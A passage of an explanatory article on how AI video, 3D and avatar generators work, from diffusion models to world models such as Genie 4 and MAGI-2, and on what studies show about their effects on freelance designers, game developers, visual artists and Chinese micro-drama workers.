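# Social effects of realistic AI-generated video and 3D content

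## What can video and 3D generators make, and how do they work?

Synthetic media are images, sound, video and 3D content produced wholly or largely by AI systems. Generated still images reached a mass public in 2022. Video with matching sound followed a few years later, as did 3D objects and scenes that a person can move through. By late 2026, much of this material looks close to camera footage or the work of a trained 3D artist. This matters to people who make films, games and graphics for a living, to viewers who rely on recordings, and to anyone whose face or voice a system can copy. How much it matters depends on what the systems produce, and "AI video" is a loose name for three different products.

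The most familiar output is the video clip, a finished file that runs from a few seconds to half a minute and plays the same way every time. Its maker can trim or regenerate it, but nobody can change the viewing angle within the clip. A 3D asset is an object or place stored as a shape that software can light, move and film from any angle, so a studio can use the same street in a game, an advertisement and a film. A live scene comes from a world model, a system that generates the user's surroundings in real time as they move and act. The user can explore the scene much as they would a game, but it isn't built from stored 3D objects.

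Companies use the term "world model" more loosely than that. Google researchers interviewed for heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* acknowledge that companies use it for very different things that can hardly be compared directly. They think the field is roughly where language models were in 2021.

### Clips

A text-to-video model turns a written description, and often some reference images, into a video clip. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking in which built-in sound is expected, standard clips run 15 to 30 seconds, and at least one of the top three models has open weights. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own machines, outside its developer's filters.

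The Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released MAGI-2, one of the leading video generators, in late November 2026. According to *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026), it generates half a minute of video at 25 frames a second, with dialogue, sound effects, ambience and music in the same pass. Users can supply up to ten images, five videos and five audio recordings as references. MAGI-2 tied for first place on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where raters compare clips without knowing which model made them. Across four tasks, it averaged 1150 points and its smaller August preview averaged 999. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would prefer the newer model about seven times in ten. These votes don't measure whether people would mistake a clip for a real recording.

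Prices have dropped too. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes 15-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels for $0.07 a second, about 30% less than before, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). A full clip costs $1.05. MAGI-2 costs half a yuan a second, a tenth of the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, according to *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面). Thirty seconds cost 15 yuan, or around two US dollars.

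### Inside a video diffusion model

Most video generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, counted video generation papers at the three main computer vision conferences. In 2025, diffusion accounted for 321 papers and generative adversarial networks for 21, down from a peak of 69. In this older method, one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them.

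Video generation begins with compression because raw video contains so much data. A 15-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second has 360 frames of 921,600 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers for its colour, so the clip contains about 995 million numbers. An encoder network compresses these into a smaller grid called the latent representation. For example, an encoder might reduce width and height by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and keep 16 numbers at each remaining position. The grid would then have 160 by 90 by 90 positions and hold about 20.7 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original. The ratio varies between systems. A decoder network, trained together with the encoder, turns the grid back into pixels.

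Next comes the noise. During training, the software takes the compressed version of a real clip, z₀, and mixes it with random numbers ε:

zₜ = aₜ · z₀ + bₜ · ε

The step t sets the proportions. At low t the clip is nearly intact, and at the highest t almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives the noisy grid zₜ, the step t and a condition c, typically a caption. Its task is to predict the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network to make this error small on average, over many clips, captions and noise levels:

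average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ stands for the network's prediction. The advantage over the adversarial method lies in the quality of the correction. A network that learns from a fake-catcher gets back a single number for how real its output seemed. A denoising network gets a correction for every value in the grid, and the task becomes an ordinary regression problem, which is far more stable to train.

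Generation reverses this process. The software fills a grid with pure noise, uses the trained network to predict the noise in it, subtracts a portion, and repeats, many times in the standard form. The text shapes the result through guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it at every step, and the software exaggerates the difference between them.

guided prediction = prediction without text + g × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

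A larger g makes the clip match the caption more closely, but if g is too large, the colours become garish and detail smears. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean grid into frames.

A video's frames also have to be consistent with one another. Early systems flickered, with a shirt or a face changing shape between frames. The remedy is attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the grid draw on others, including those in earlier and later frames. The illustrative grid above has about 1.3 million positions, and if each one drew on all the others, the network would have to weigh some 1.7 trillion pairs at every step. Doubling the length of the clip quadruples that figure. Designers reduce the computation by grouping positions or by treating space and time separately, but the amount required largely explains why clips still last only seconds.

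Hu and colleagues also note that training captions tend to describe a clip as if it were a photograph ("a dog running") and leave out that the dog sped up, turned left and jumped. As a result, models learn less about controlling movement than about appearance.

Two developments, distillation and autoregressive generation, affect cost and speed. In distillation, engineers train a second network to do in one or a few passes what the original does in many. Autoregressive generation produces a video piece by piece, each conditioned on those before it, as a language model produces words. It accounts for a small share of the conference papers (37 in 2025), but live scenes depend on it.

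### 3D assets

Game engines need geometry and can do little with a video clip. The geometry is usually a mesh, a surface of connected polygons that graphics chips draw very quickly and artists can edit with tools developed over decades. Gaussian splats, a newer format, store a scene as many small, soft, coloured blobs and are good at reproducing the look of a real place from any viewpoint.

The obstacle for 3D generators was data. The internet holds billions of captioned pictures and comparatively few good 3D models. Score distillation, a method from 2022, got round the shortage by borrowing an image model that had already learned from pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Schrödinger Bridge*, set out how it works. The software starts with a rough 3D object whose adjustable numbers, θ, might be the position, colour and opacity of every splat. It renders the object from a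 random camera angle to get a picture x, adds noise to the picture, and has the image model predict the noise, given the text prompt. The correction to the object is

E[ w(t) · (predicted noise − added noise) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Here E is an average over noise levels, noise samples and camera angles, and w(t) is a weight for each noise level. If the picture already fits the prompt, the predicted noise roughly matches the added noise and little changes. If they differ, the difference shows how each pixel should change, and ∂x/∂θ converts pixel changes into changes to the object. The software repeats this from different camera angles until the object looks right from all sides.

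The results were often recognisable at a glance, with colours too strong and surfaces too smooth. Li and colleagues trace both faults largely to guidance, which standard score distillation needed at a strength of around 100 to keep the object faithful to the text. Their method builds a more direct path from the current rendering to a cleaned-up version of the same view, and in their comparisons it gives good objects at a strength of 20. It still refines each object separately, which is slow when someone needs hundreds.

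*Marble* (2025), from the start-up World Labs, describes a system that builds a 3D world from text, images, video or a coarse 3D layout. It exports the world as Gaussian splats, a mesh or a video, which other software can use. Users can supply different pictures for different parts of a scene, such as the front and back of a room, and Marble combines them. They can also edit, extend and combine finished worlds. Given only a single picture or a short prompt, the system has to invent everything the user left out, and World Labs acknowledges that this is sometimes a drawback for people with a specific place in mind. Although World Labs calls Marble a world model, it produces 3D assets that users receive as files.

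### Avatars

People are a special case because copying them can harm them. A likeness is the set of features by which others recognise someone, such as their face, body, voice and way of moving. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's likeness, made with or without consent. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

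*How to Build Digital Humans?* (Zielonka, Kirschstein et al., 2026) divides the making of an avatar into three stages. First, a developer uses a large collection of scans, photographs or video to train a prior, a statistical model of how humans in general look and move. This can be very expensive, but the developer does it only once. Next, an end user creates an avatar of a particular person from studio footage shot with many cameras, a few snapshots, or a single image. The last stage is animation, which has to run for every frame, ideally in real time on a phone or headset.

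The prior makes it possible to reconstruct a head from a few photographs. A photograph taken from the front doesn't show the back of the head or how the cheeks fold when the person laughs, so many different heads could match it. The prior fills in the missing details with what is typical. Developers build one common kind of prior, the morphable model, by fitting the same template mesh to many 3D scans and reducing the variation among them to a few controls for face shape, expression and pose. They attach Gaussian splats to the surface of the mesh, so that the splats around the jaw move when the expression controls open the mouth.

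Zielonka and colleagues write the last stage as

I = R( f(M, L), π )

where M is the movement or expression, L the lighting, π the camera position, f the 3D figure in that pose and R the software that draws it as an image I. Identity does not appear among the inputs, because the creation stage has already fixed it. The movements can therefore come from anybody. An actor can drive the avatar of someone who never made the gesture, and it will still look like that person. Where the photographs ran out, on the other hand, the avatar shows a plausible guess about a human being rather than a record of this one.

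Many systems synthesise video of a person directly, without building a 3D figure first. This tends to be simpler and is enough when the output is an ordinary film. 3D avatars are worth the extra work in virtual reality and video meetings, where the viewpoint changes freely and the face has to look consistent from every angle.

### Live scenes

Live scenes grew out of video generation. According to *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google's Genie 2, from late 2024, was a latent diffusion model that generated video frames in response to keyboard input. Its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute.

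Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call it Google DeepMind's first world model to allow interaction in real time. It generates 24 frames a second at 720p, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each. Every new frame depends on the text description, the user's latest movement and the earlier frames. Staying consistent with those earlier frames is hard. If a user walks away from a building and returns a minute later, the model has to find the relevant frames and match them. Small errors also carry into later frames and accumulate. A clip generator avoids much of this trouble because it can adjust the whole video at once.

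Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. They describe this consistency as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed a map into the system. Genie infers where a wall should be from recent frames, and in its scenes water can flow, characters can walk in, and a typed instruction can change the weather. Marble stores each scene in a file, so a wall will be in the same place a week later, but nothing moves unless somebody animates it.

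Google opened the technology to paying customers on 29 January 2026 with a web application called Project Genie. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) describe a prototype in which users sketch a world from text and images, preview and adjust the picture, choose a first-person or third-person view, and then move around. Sessions stopped at 60 seconds, and users could download a video of what they had seen. Users could not at first change a world by typing, and access required a $250-a-month subscription, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Project Genie Is Not for You*. Shares in several game companies fell after the release.

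*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, better physics and more natural human motion on 27 October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and generates ambient noise and dialogue that adapts to what happens. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks complicated requests into smaller steps, checks the scene as it unfolds, and revises the plan when the user intervenes. Genie 4 opened to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A day later, Google let outside developers build it into their own products (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

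The duration figures for Genie all come from Google, which sells the system, and they variously measure how long a scene stays coherent, how far back the model can refer, or how long a customer may play. Gangwar calls two minutes double the limit of Genie 3, but that is true only of Genie 3's one-minute memory or the one-minute sessions of Project Genie. Google had credited Genie 3 with several minutes of consistency. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's product page, gives around a minute of continuous interaction. Either way, a session lasts a minute or two, while a video game lasts hours.

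### What still goes wrong

Google DeepMind acknowledges several faults in Genie 4. Details shift and objects can change or vanish, and this gets worse with longer scenes, more complicated typed changes, and more movement by the user. Interactions among several independent characters remain difficult. Legible text often appears only if the user included it in the description. Sound is not always accurate, and real places are not reproduced exactly, so a generated Lisbon street may look like Lisbon but match no actual street there.

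Physics is a weak point for these generators, though better pictures can hide the errors. A generator learns how falling, splashing and colliding usually look but does not separately calculate forces, so it can get unusual cases wrong. Google says Genie 4 has improved on collisions and aerodynamics. However, 刘 (2026) notes in *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Google still lists complex physical interaction, spatial accuracy and long-term consistency as unsolved problems.

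According to the same report, Google's testers used Genie 4 to turn rough ideas into explorable prototypes before writing any engine code, and film-makers used it to try out camera moves, lighting and dialogue. But Zhang Junbo, who heads Unity China, the local arm of the game engine company, told the outlet before the launch that he doubted a single sentence would produce a game. Games need rules, balanced numbers and years of upkeep, and a generated scene has none of these. Zhang has a commercial interest in game engines, but his point about rules holds, at least for sessions of a minute or two. He also agrees that AI will remake the production of games, which now requires dozens of trades.

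### Why price and realism matter

The price per second of generated video limits how much filming a client could in principle replace. Generating a 90-second episode of a micro-drama, a serial made for phones, costs 45 yuan on MAGI-2. Most shots need several attempts, but even ten attempts at every shot would bring the generation cost to only 450 yuan, with writing, choosing and editing on top. To replace someone's work, the output must also be good enough for the client and in the right form. Background artists for films compete with generated clips, while environment artists for games compete with exported meshes. For now, Genie's scenes compete mostly with early prototypes.

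Low cost and realism both make it harder to judge whether footage is authentic. Staging a convincing scene used to take money and a crew, so the expense was weak evidence that footage was real. A generated clip costs about a dollar, which removes that evidence. Users can also request the traces by which people recognise a recording. Google DeepMind's sample prompts include film grain, handheld shake and "found-footage feeling", and one specifies "Real place, cinema, not render". Google puts a watermark, SynthID, into everything Genie 4 generates. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that marks it as generated, whereas provenance data are a record attached to the file of how it was made and edited. Either helps only if it survives copying and somebody checks for it.

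A convincing copy of a person's face can deceive their employer, bank or family. The cost of making one used to protect most people, because only film studios could afford it and they had little reason to copy a private person. Now the developer has already paid to train a model on what people look like in general, and copying a particular person can take as little as a single photograph.

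## Have artists, designers and game developers lost work?

The earliest clear evidence comes from freelance platforms. Clients there post small jobs one at a time and can stop immediately, whereas studios take months or years to change how many salaried artists they employ. The platforms also record every post, so economists could compare posts from the months before and after the first widely used image generators, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public between July and September 2022.

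### The fall in job posts

The most cited study is *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), published in *Management Science*, with the workings set out in a February 2024 working paper. The economists collected 1,386,642 job posts from a large freelance platform, posted between July 2021 and July 2023, and grouped them by the skills that clients tended to request together. After the image generators arrived, posts for image work fell 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio services and video services, which the economists class as manual-intensive. The fall was 18.49% in graphic design and 15.57% in 3D modelling.

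The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose clients post 1,000 design jobs a week before the image generators are released and 720 afterwards, a fall of 28%, while data entry posts fall 10%, from 500 to 450. If design posts had also fallen 10%, there would have been 900. The actual 720 is 20% below that, and researchers attribute this 20% to the generators.

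The real estimate works the same way, except that Demirci and colleagues counted weekly posts in each of 61 countries and took logarithms, so that differences read roughly as percentages. Their averages are:

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
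| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

The last three categories fell by 0.153 on average. Subtracting that leaves falls of 0.207 for graphic design and 0.167 for 3D modelling. Converted back from logarithms, these are falls of 18.7% and 15.4%, which match the published results apart from rounding.

Several checks support the finding. The two groups moved in parallel before July 2022, and when the economists tested false arrival dates for the generators, they found no effect. ChatGPT can't explain the whole fall, because image posts were already down about 13% when it came out in November 2022.

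The 3D modelling result is much weaker than the one for graphic design. When the economists reran the analysis with three other statistical methods, one of them, designed for effects that vary between groups or over time, put the fall at about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The timing is also odd, because the 2022 tools made flat pictures, which were no use to a client who needed a 3D model for a game or a factory. Some clients probably wanted only a rendered image of a product and switched to a generator. But 3D freelancers also sell to game studios, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then began to cut staff. Difference-in-differences removes only slumps that hit every category, so it would not remove one that hit 3D artists but spared data-entry clerks.

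The 17% is also an average that weights every country and category equally. Audio services, about 1% of posts, count as much as data entry, at nearly 9%, and a small country counts as much as the United States. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of all the platform's posts before the generators to 30.2% afterwards, because other kinds of work, such as writing, were shrinking faster. The three comparison categories' share grew at almost the same rate, from 12.2% to 13.5%, so the ratio between the two groups fell by only about 1%. Demirci and colleagues report that their result holds when they pool the countries, and this rough check doesn't overturn it, but it does suggest that the platform's biggest markets lost less design work than the 17% implies.

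### From posts to earnings

Demirci and colleagues note that clients on the platform they studied awarded as few as a quarter of the job posts, so some of the posts that disappeared would never have led to paid work.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. They compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the releases of ChatGPT and AI image tools. Their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that freelancers in the more exposed occupations got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT, with similar losses after the image tools. An account on VoxEU puts the declines after the image tools at 2.1% for contracts and 5.2% for earnings.

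This effect is much smaller than 17%, though the two numbers measure different things. Employers may have dropped the vaguest and cheapest posts first, which were the least likely to end in a contract. The Upwork study covers only six to eight months after each release, and freelancers' losses were still growing at the end of that period. Freelancers with the best records lost the most. Hui, Reshef and Zhou think the tools let less experienced people produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients have less reason to pay for a reputation.

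Economists disagree about whether image work suffered at all. Jing Liu and colleagues also used Upwork data in 2023 and found clear drops in writing and coding but none in image-based work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats the losses in design as confirmation of the losses in writing, while *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which concerns freelancers in Kenya, points out the contradiction. Estimates for similar markets over similar months range from no effect to 17%, so the results depend heavily on the comparison group and outcome each study chose.

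### Two markets that grew

On one Chinese platform where customers commission drawings from artists, orders and revenue for anime portraits rose after an AI image model was leaked. In October 2022 hackers stole the model, which specialised in anime, from the company NovelAI and published it. Few people in China had been able to use image generators before, so *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak as a natural experiment. It compared orders for anime character portraits with orders for wallpaper art, using 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023. Average prices for the portraits fell 64%, orders rose 121%, and total revenue rose 56%.

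The researchers seem to have reported logarithmic changes as if they were percentages. As plain percentages, these three numbers can't all be right, because 36% of the old price multiplied by 2.21 times the orders gives 80% of the old revenue, a loss. They do fit together as logarithms (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). After conversion to percentages, revenue still rose, by about 75%, but artists drew more than three times as many pictures for about 47% less each.

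That is a gain only if the tools save enough time. Zhang and colleagues found that artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders afterwards, so newcomers using generators did not displace them. Nearly all the growth came from private customers buying cheap pictures for themselves, while commercial orders hardly changed. The data end four months after the leak.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image site that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, the site kept these images out of searches involving brand names, so the study used those searches as the comparison group. Where AI images were allowed, the number of active sellers per month rose 88%, new images 78% and sales 39%. The number of sellers of non-AI images fell by about 23%, or about 230 a month, and their sales dropped substantially.

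Buyers benefited from more variety and slightly better pictures, but a typical seller did worse. If sales rise 39% while the number of sellers rises 88%, average sales per seller fall by about a quarter, and sellers couldn't raise their prices to compensate because the site's prices are fixed. Photographs and drawings of people held up better than those of other subjects. The site requires a signed release for a person's likeness, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this helps human-made pictures stand apart. AI pictures almost completely took over small, specialised subjects.

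The opening of the stock-image site to AI images is the best measured case of AI widening access to a creative market. About 940 more sellers a month were active than would otherwise have been, and many of them presumably could not have taken or drawn those pictures before. The newcomers' images also replaced some of the existing sellers' work, and this effect is well measured too.

### The freelance market in 2025 and 2026

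All of these studies end before realistic video with sound existed. The most recent figures come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, who compared Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026:

| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Change relative to 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
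| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 1.34% | +0.04 | +3% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |

Video editing and animation made up a larger share of clients' job posts over this period, even as video generators improved quickly. The trend began earlier, with video and animation posts growing by about a third relative to Upwork as a whole between 2023 and 2025. This may be partly because businesses want far more video, especially for social media, and still need people to assemble it. Chin and colleagues also found that "AI-generated video" and similar tasks were becoming more common among posts that ask for AI skills, and that fixed budgets for such posts were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same kind of work. These findings suggest that some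 freelancers are earning money by using the generators.

These are shares of Upwork's job posts, and a share can rise while the number of posts falls. If Upwork had lost a fifth of all its posts over the year, video and animation would have lost about 7% of theirs despite the gain in the table. Chin and colleagues give no totals or earnings for these categories. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers complement each other.

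In the older study, Demirci and colleagues included video services in the group they treated as unaffected. If the growth in demand for video had separate causes, design work would appear to have fallen even if clients posted as many design jobs as before.

A longer study of language work, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the occupations most exposed to language models, such as translation, fell about 7% relative to unexposed ones. In the last twelve months the gap was 9.6%. Clients also came to care less about experience and reputation and slightly more about price. These results give no evidence that the early losses were temporary, at least for translators and writers.

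Siddiq and Zhang's study doesn't show whether designers lost work, because it measures exposure to language models. On that measure, graphic designers score 0 out of 1, and animators and illustrators score 0.05. The study therefore counts designers among the people unaffected by AI. If image generators were taking work from them, the gap between that group and the exposed group would shrink, and the study would understate the harm done by AI as a whole.

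*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh, a country that sells design work abroad. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI tools and seven said that AI was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old designer and video editor, said that a logo that once took three to five days now takes 15 minutes at most. If logo prices fall as much as the time needed to make them, he will need many more clients to earn the same amount. Thirty interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

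### Which parts of 3D work can a generator do?

None of these studies divides 3D work into its stages, though software can take over some stages much more fully than others. Making a dock worker character who walks around and talks in a game is a useful example.

Making a game character starts with concept art, drawings that settle what the character looks like. Image generators are very good at this and can give a designer fifty versions in a morning. People still choose among them and keep the game's characters consistent in style. Clients now sometimes do the first round themselves. A 3D artist surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) described having to build on AI images supplied by clients, which no concept artist had been paid to draw.

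Modelling turns the drawing into a mesh, and generators can now make a mesh from a sentence or a picture. A generated crate at the far end of the dock may be good enough to use without changes. The dock worker is harder because the generator has to fill in his back, which the drawing doesn't show.

The next step is surface clean-up. A generated mesh often has far more polygons than it needs, in no particular arrangement. A game has to redraw them many times a second, and the polygons at a character's elbow have to run in rings around the joint, or the sleeve will crumple when the arm bends. Artists fix the mesh by laying a new, tidier surface over the old one, which they call retopology. Software can automate much of this for objects that never bend, but artists usually still check and correct faces and hands manually because players see them up close.

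Texturing gives a 3D model's surface its colour and material. Generators can paint a convincing oilskin coat for a dock worker, but a recurring fault is that the colours include shadows, which stay in place when he steps under a lamp. An artist, or a better generator, has to separate the colour of the cloth from the light that falls on it.

Rigging puts a skeleton and controls inside a figure so that an animator can move it. Automatic tools can fit a standard skeleton to an ordinary human body, and avatars of human heads come with built-in expression controls. Rigging a horse with a rider, or a coat that has to swing separately from the legs, still takes a specialist.

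Software can likewise do only part of the animation. It can copy a movement from video of an actor, which makes a plain walk easy to produce. But players can make the dock worker stop, turn or stumble at any moment, so somebody has to join the movements together and make them respond to the controls without a delay. Somebody also has to work out how he moves when he is lying to the player, which is an acting decision.

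Lighting is the last stage. The game engine calculates how light falls, and an artist places the lights and decides what the player should notice. A video generator does the work of every stage at once. The resulting video is enough for a background shot in a film, but a game also needs what each stage produces.

Automating part of a job reduces the hours each asset takes. Whether a studio then employs fewer artists depends on whether it asks for more assets. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33% of the artists said that clients and employers now expected work sooner, so some of the time saved may go to clients and employers.

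### The games industry

The Game Developers Conference, the industry's main professional gathering, surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January. Of the respondents, 54% lived in the United States. Some 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, while 7% said the effect was positive. Among visual and technical artists, 64% said it was negative. Of all respondents, 36% used generative AI tools at work, and 28% had been laid off in the previous two years.

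News reports often quote a rise in negative opinion of AI from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. GDC publishes those numbers but warns that changes to its survey make years difficult to compare and that reliable comparisons won't be possible until 2027. The 2026 survey included more people from marketing, business and investment. That change alone probably didn't cause the rise, because business staff were friendlier to AI than artists and programmers were, and adding them should have lowered the negative figure. But GDC also changed its questions and recruitment, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes from a real shift in opinion. The 2026 figure can still be used by itself.

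Layoffs and dislike of AI among game developers do not show that AI caused the layoffs. GDC asked people whose employers had made layoffs which reasons the company gave, allowing up to three answers. Of those respondents, 43% said restructuring, 38% said budget cuts, 38% said market conditions and 32% said cancelled projects. Only about 6% said the company had cited automation or AI. Companies may prefer not to mention AI, and "restructuring" can cover many causes. When answering in their own words, respondents themselves named AI as a cause, along with mismanagement, greed and tariffs.

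The pattern of layoffs doesn't suggest that image tools caused them either. Game designers, a group in which GDC includes writers, reported the most layoffs over the past year, at 20%, compared with 17% overall. If generated art had been the main cause, artists should have reported the most. The industry also had reasons to shrink that were unrelated to AI. It hired quickly during the pandemic, assuming the boom would last, and GDC traces the layoffs that followed to that period.

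Only 19% of the respondents who use AI tools generate assets with them, while 81% use them for research and brainstorming and 35% for prototypes. Since 36% of respondents use the tools, about 7% of all respondents generate assets with AI. GDC doesn't give the figure for artists alone, so the share in art departments might be quite different. Several respondents keep AI output out of the finished game. One audio director said that generated material never reaches players, and a solo developer used AI to keep up with competitors but refused to put its output in the game. But a senior artist in Ukraine said, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

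The survey took place before Google released Project Genie at the end of January 2026. Shares in Unity (which sells a game engine), Roblox (a platform for user-made games) and Take-Two (the publisher of Grand Theft Auto) fell afterwards. Unity's management replied that generated worlds would complement its engine, as a company would be expected to say after its share price dropped. The falls reflect only investors' expectations about future profits. Investors may have expected games to become cheap to make, giving the established companies many more rivals, which could mean fewer jobs at Take-Two and more elsewhere. Project Genie could not have replaced a team at any studio, because its sessions lasted only one minute.

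### Film, animation and advertising in the US and Europe

Film crews, visual effects companies and advertising agencies mostly put workers on payroll or find them through personal contacts, so data from Upwork misses most of this hiring. Good evidence on these jobs is scarce outside China, where the micro-drama industry cut actors and crews in 2026. The broadest official figures cover American artists of every kind.

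Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used a government survey of employers and the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey for 2017 to 2024. He compared artistic occupations by their exposure, meaning how much language models could help with the work. Through 2023, he found little sign that the more exposed artists earned less. The employment results were less clear, and some versions of the analysis showed weaker growth in exposed occupations in 2023. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he adds that hours changed more clearly than pay, perhaps because artists were trying more versions of their work without being paid more.

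Makridis's result is evidence against a sudden collapse of artists' incomes in the first year after ChatGPT. It is much less informative about visual effects artists in 2026, because he measured exposure to language models, as Siddiq and Zhang did in their Upwork study, and his earnings findings end before text-to-video models were of much use. An average across an occupation can also hide losses among beginners. Makridis doesn't present the result as reassuring and thinks the effects may appear first in hiring and contracts.

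Artists' own accounts are far gloomier. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, designers, animators and videographers. Most were in the United States, Canada and Europe, and the researchers checked portfolios or other evidence for those they recruited online. Among the respondents, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. One art director and 3D artist had been fired. One illustrator said publishing clients forbade AI while advertising was using it more and more.

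The researchers found these people through a convention, trusted contacts and the first author's social networks, and told them that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace. Artists with a grievance were more likely to answer, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Recruitment can greatly change the results. In their survey, 85% of artists never used generative AI, while Adobe, which sells generative tools, announced that 86% of the 16,000 creators it surveyed in eight countries in 2025 used it. Both figures could be accurate for the people who answered, but neither describes artists in general. The 54% of respondents who reported a drop in income are good evidence that many people have been harmed, but the survey can't reliably show how many.

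Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue the other side in *Dream Machine*. Peter Woodbridge, who runs a creative studio of about fifty people in the north-west of England, argues that the ability to draw, light, model and edit has been the bottleneck of professional creative work for a century. Now that software supplies much of that ability, he writes, a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can make work whose surface quality approaches what a full studio produced in 2020, and somebody with a good idea and no money could make a film that no producer would have paid for. Woodbridge's studio tested Marble, World Labs' 3D generator, before its release, so he has firsthand knowledge of the technology but may be biased in its favour. He also reports hearing the head of a games studio call AI "an expensive mistake".

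The low price of generated video supports part of his argument, because the financial barrier for amateurs was mostly the cost of cameras, crews and sets. But amateurs who can now make a film may still not be paid for it. On the stock-image site, the number of sellers grew more than twice as fast as sales, even though the platform found buyers for newcomers. A first-time director who releases a generated film has to compete for an audience with everyone else who has just been given the same tools.

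## What did AI-made dramas do to actors and crews in China?

AI video software now lets small teams with little money reach hundreds of millions of viewers in China with generated serials, and it has taken work from the actors and crews who used to film such serials. These micro-dramas are made of vertical video episodes that each end on a cliffhanger, and a whole story lasts one to two hours. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, valued the market at 50.4 billion yuan in 2024 (about $7.3 billion), more than Chinese cinemas took that year. The association counted about 219,000 people working directly in micro-dramas and another 428,000 in trades that depend on them, according to Ma's *China’s Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*.

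The industry then grew so fast that these numbers were soon out of date. In *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University study, 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) estimated that it provided 690,000 direct jobs in 2025: 450,000 in production teams, 207,000 for extras and 32,000 for principal actors. No official statistics cover this workforce, so they used site visits, interviews and a model. They also estimated 36.85 million days of direct work, or about 53 days a year per person. Most of these jobs were a series of shoots that each lasted about a week, and a producer could stop hiring by not starting the next one.

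Many of the shoots took place in Hengdian, a film town in Zhejiang province. *AI冲击下的横店* (刘, 2026) reports that the town received 4,016 crews for vertical micro-dramas in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Extras there earned 80 to 150 yuan a day. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) describes an actor, Cheng Qiao, who earned 800 to 1,500 yuan a day in leading or supporting roles, and more than 10,000 yuan in a good month.

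### After Seedance 2.0

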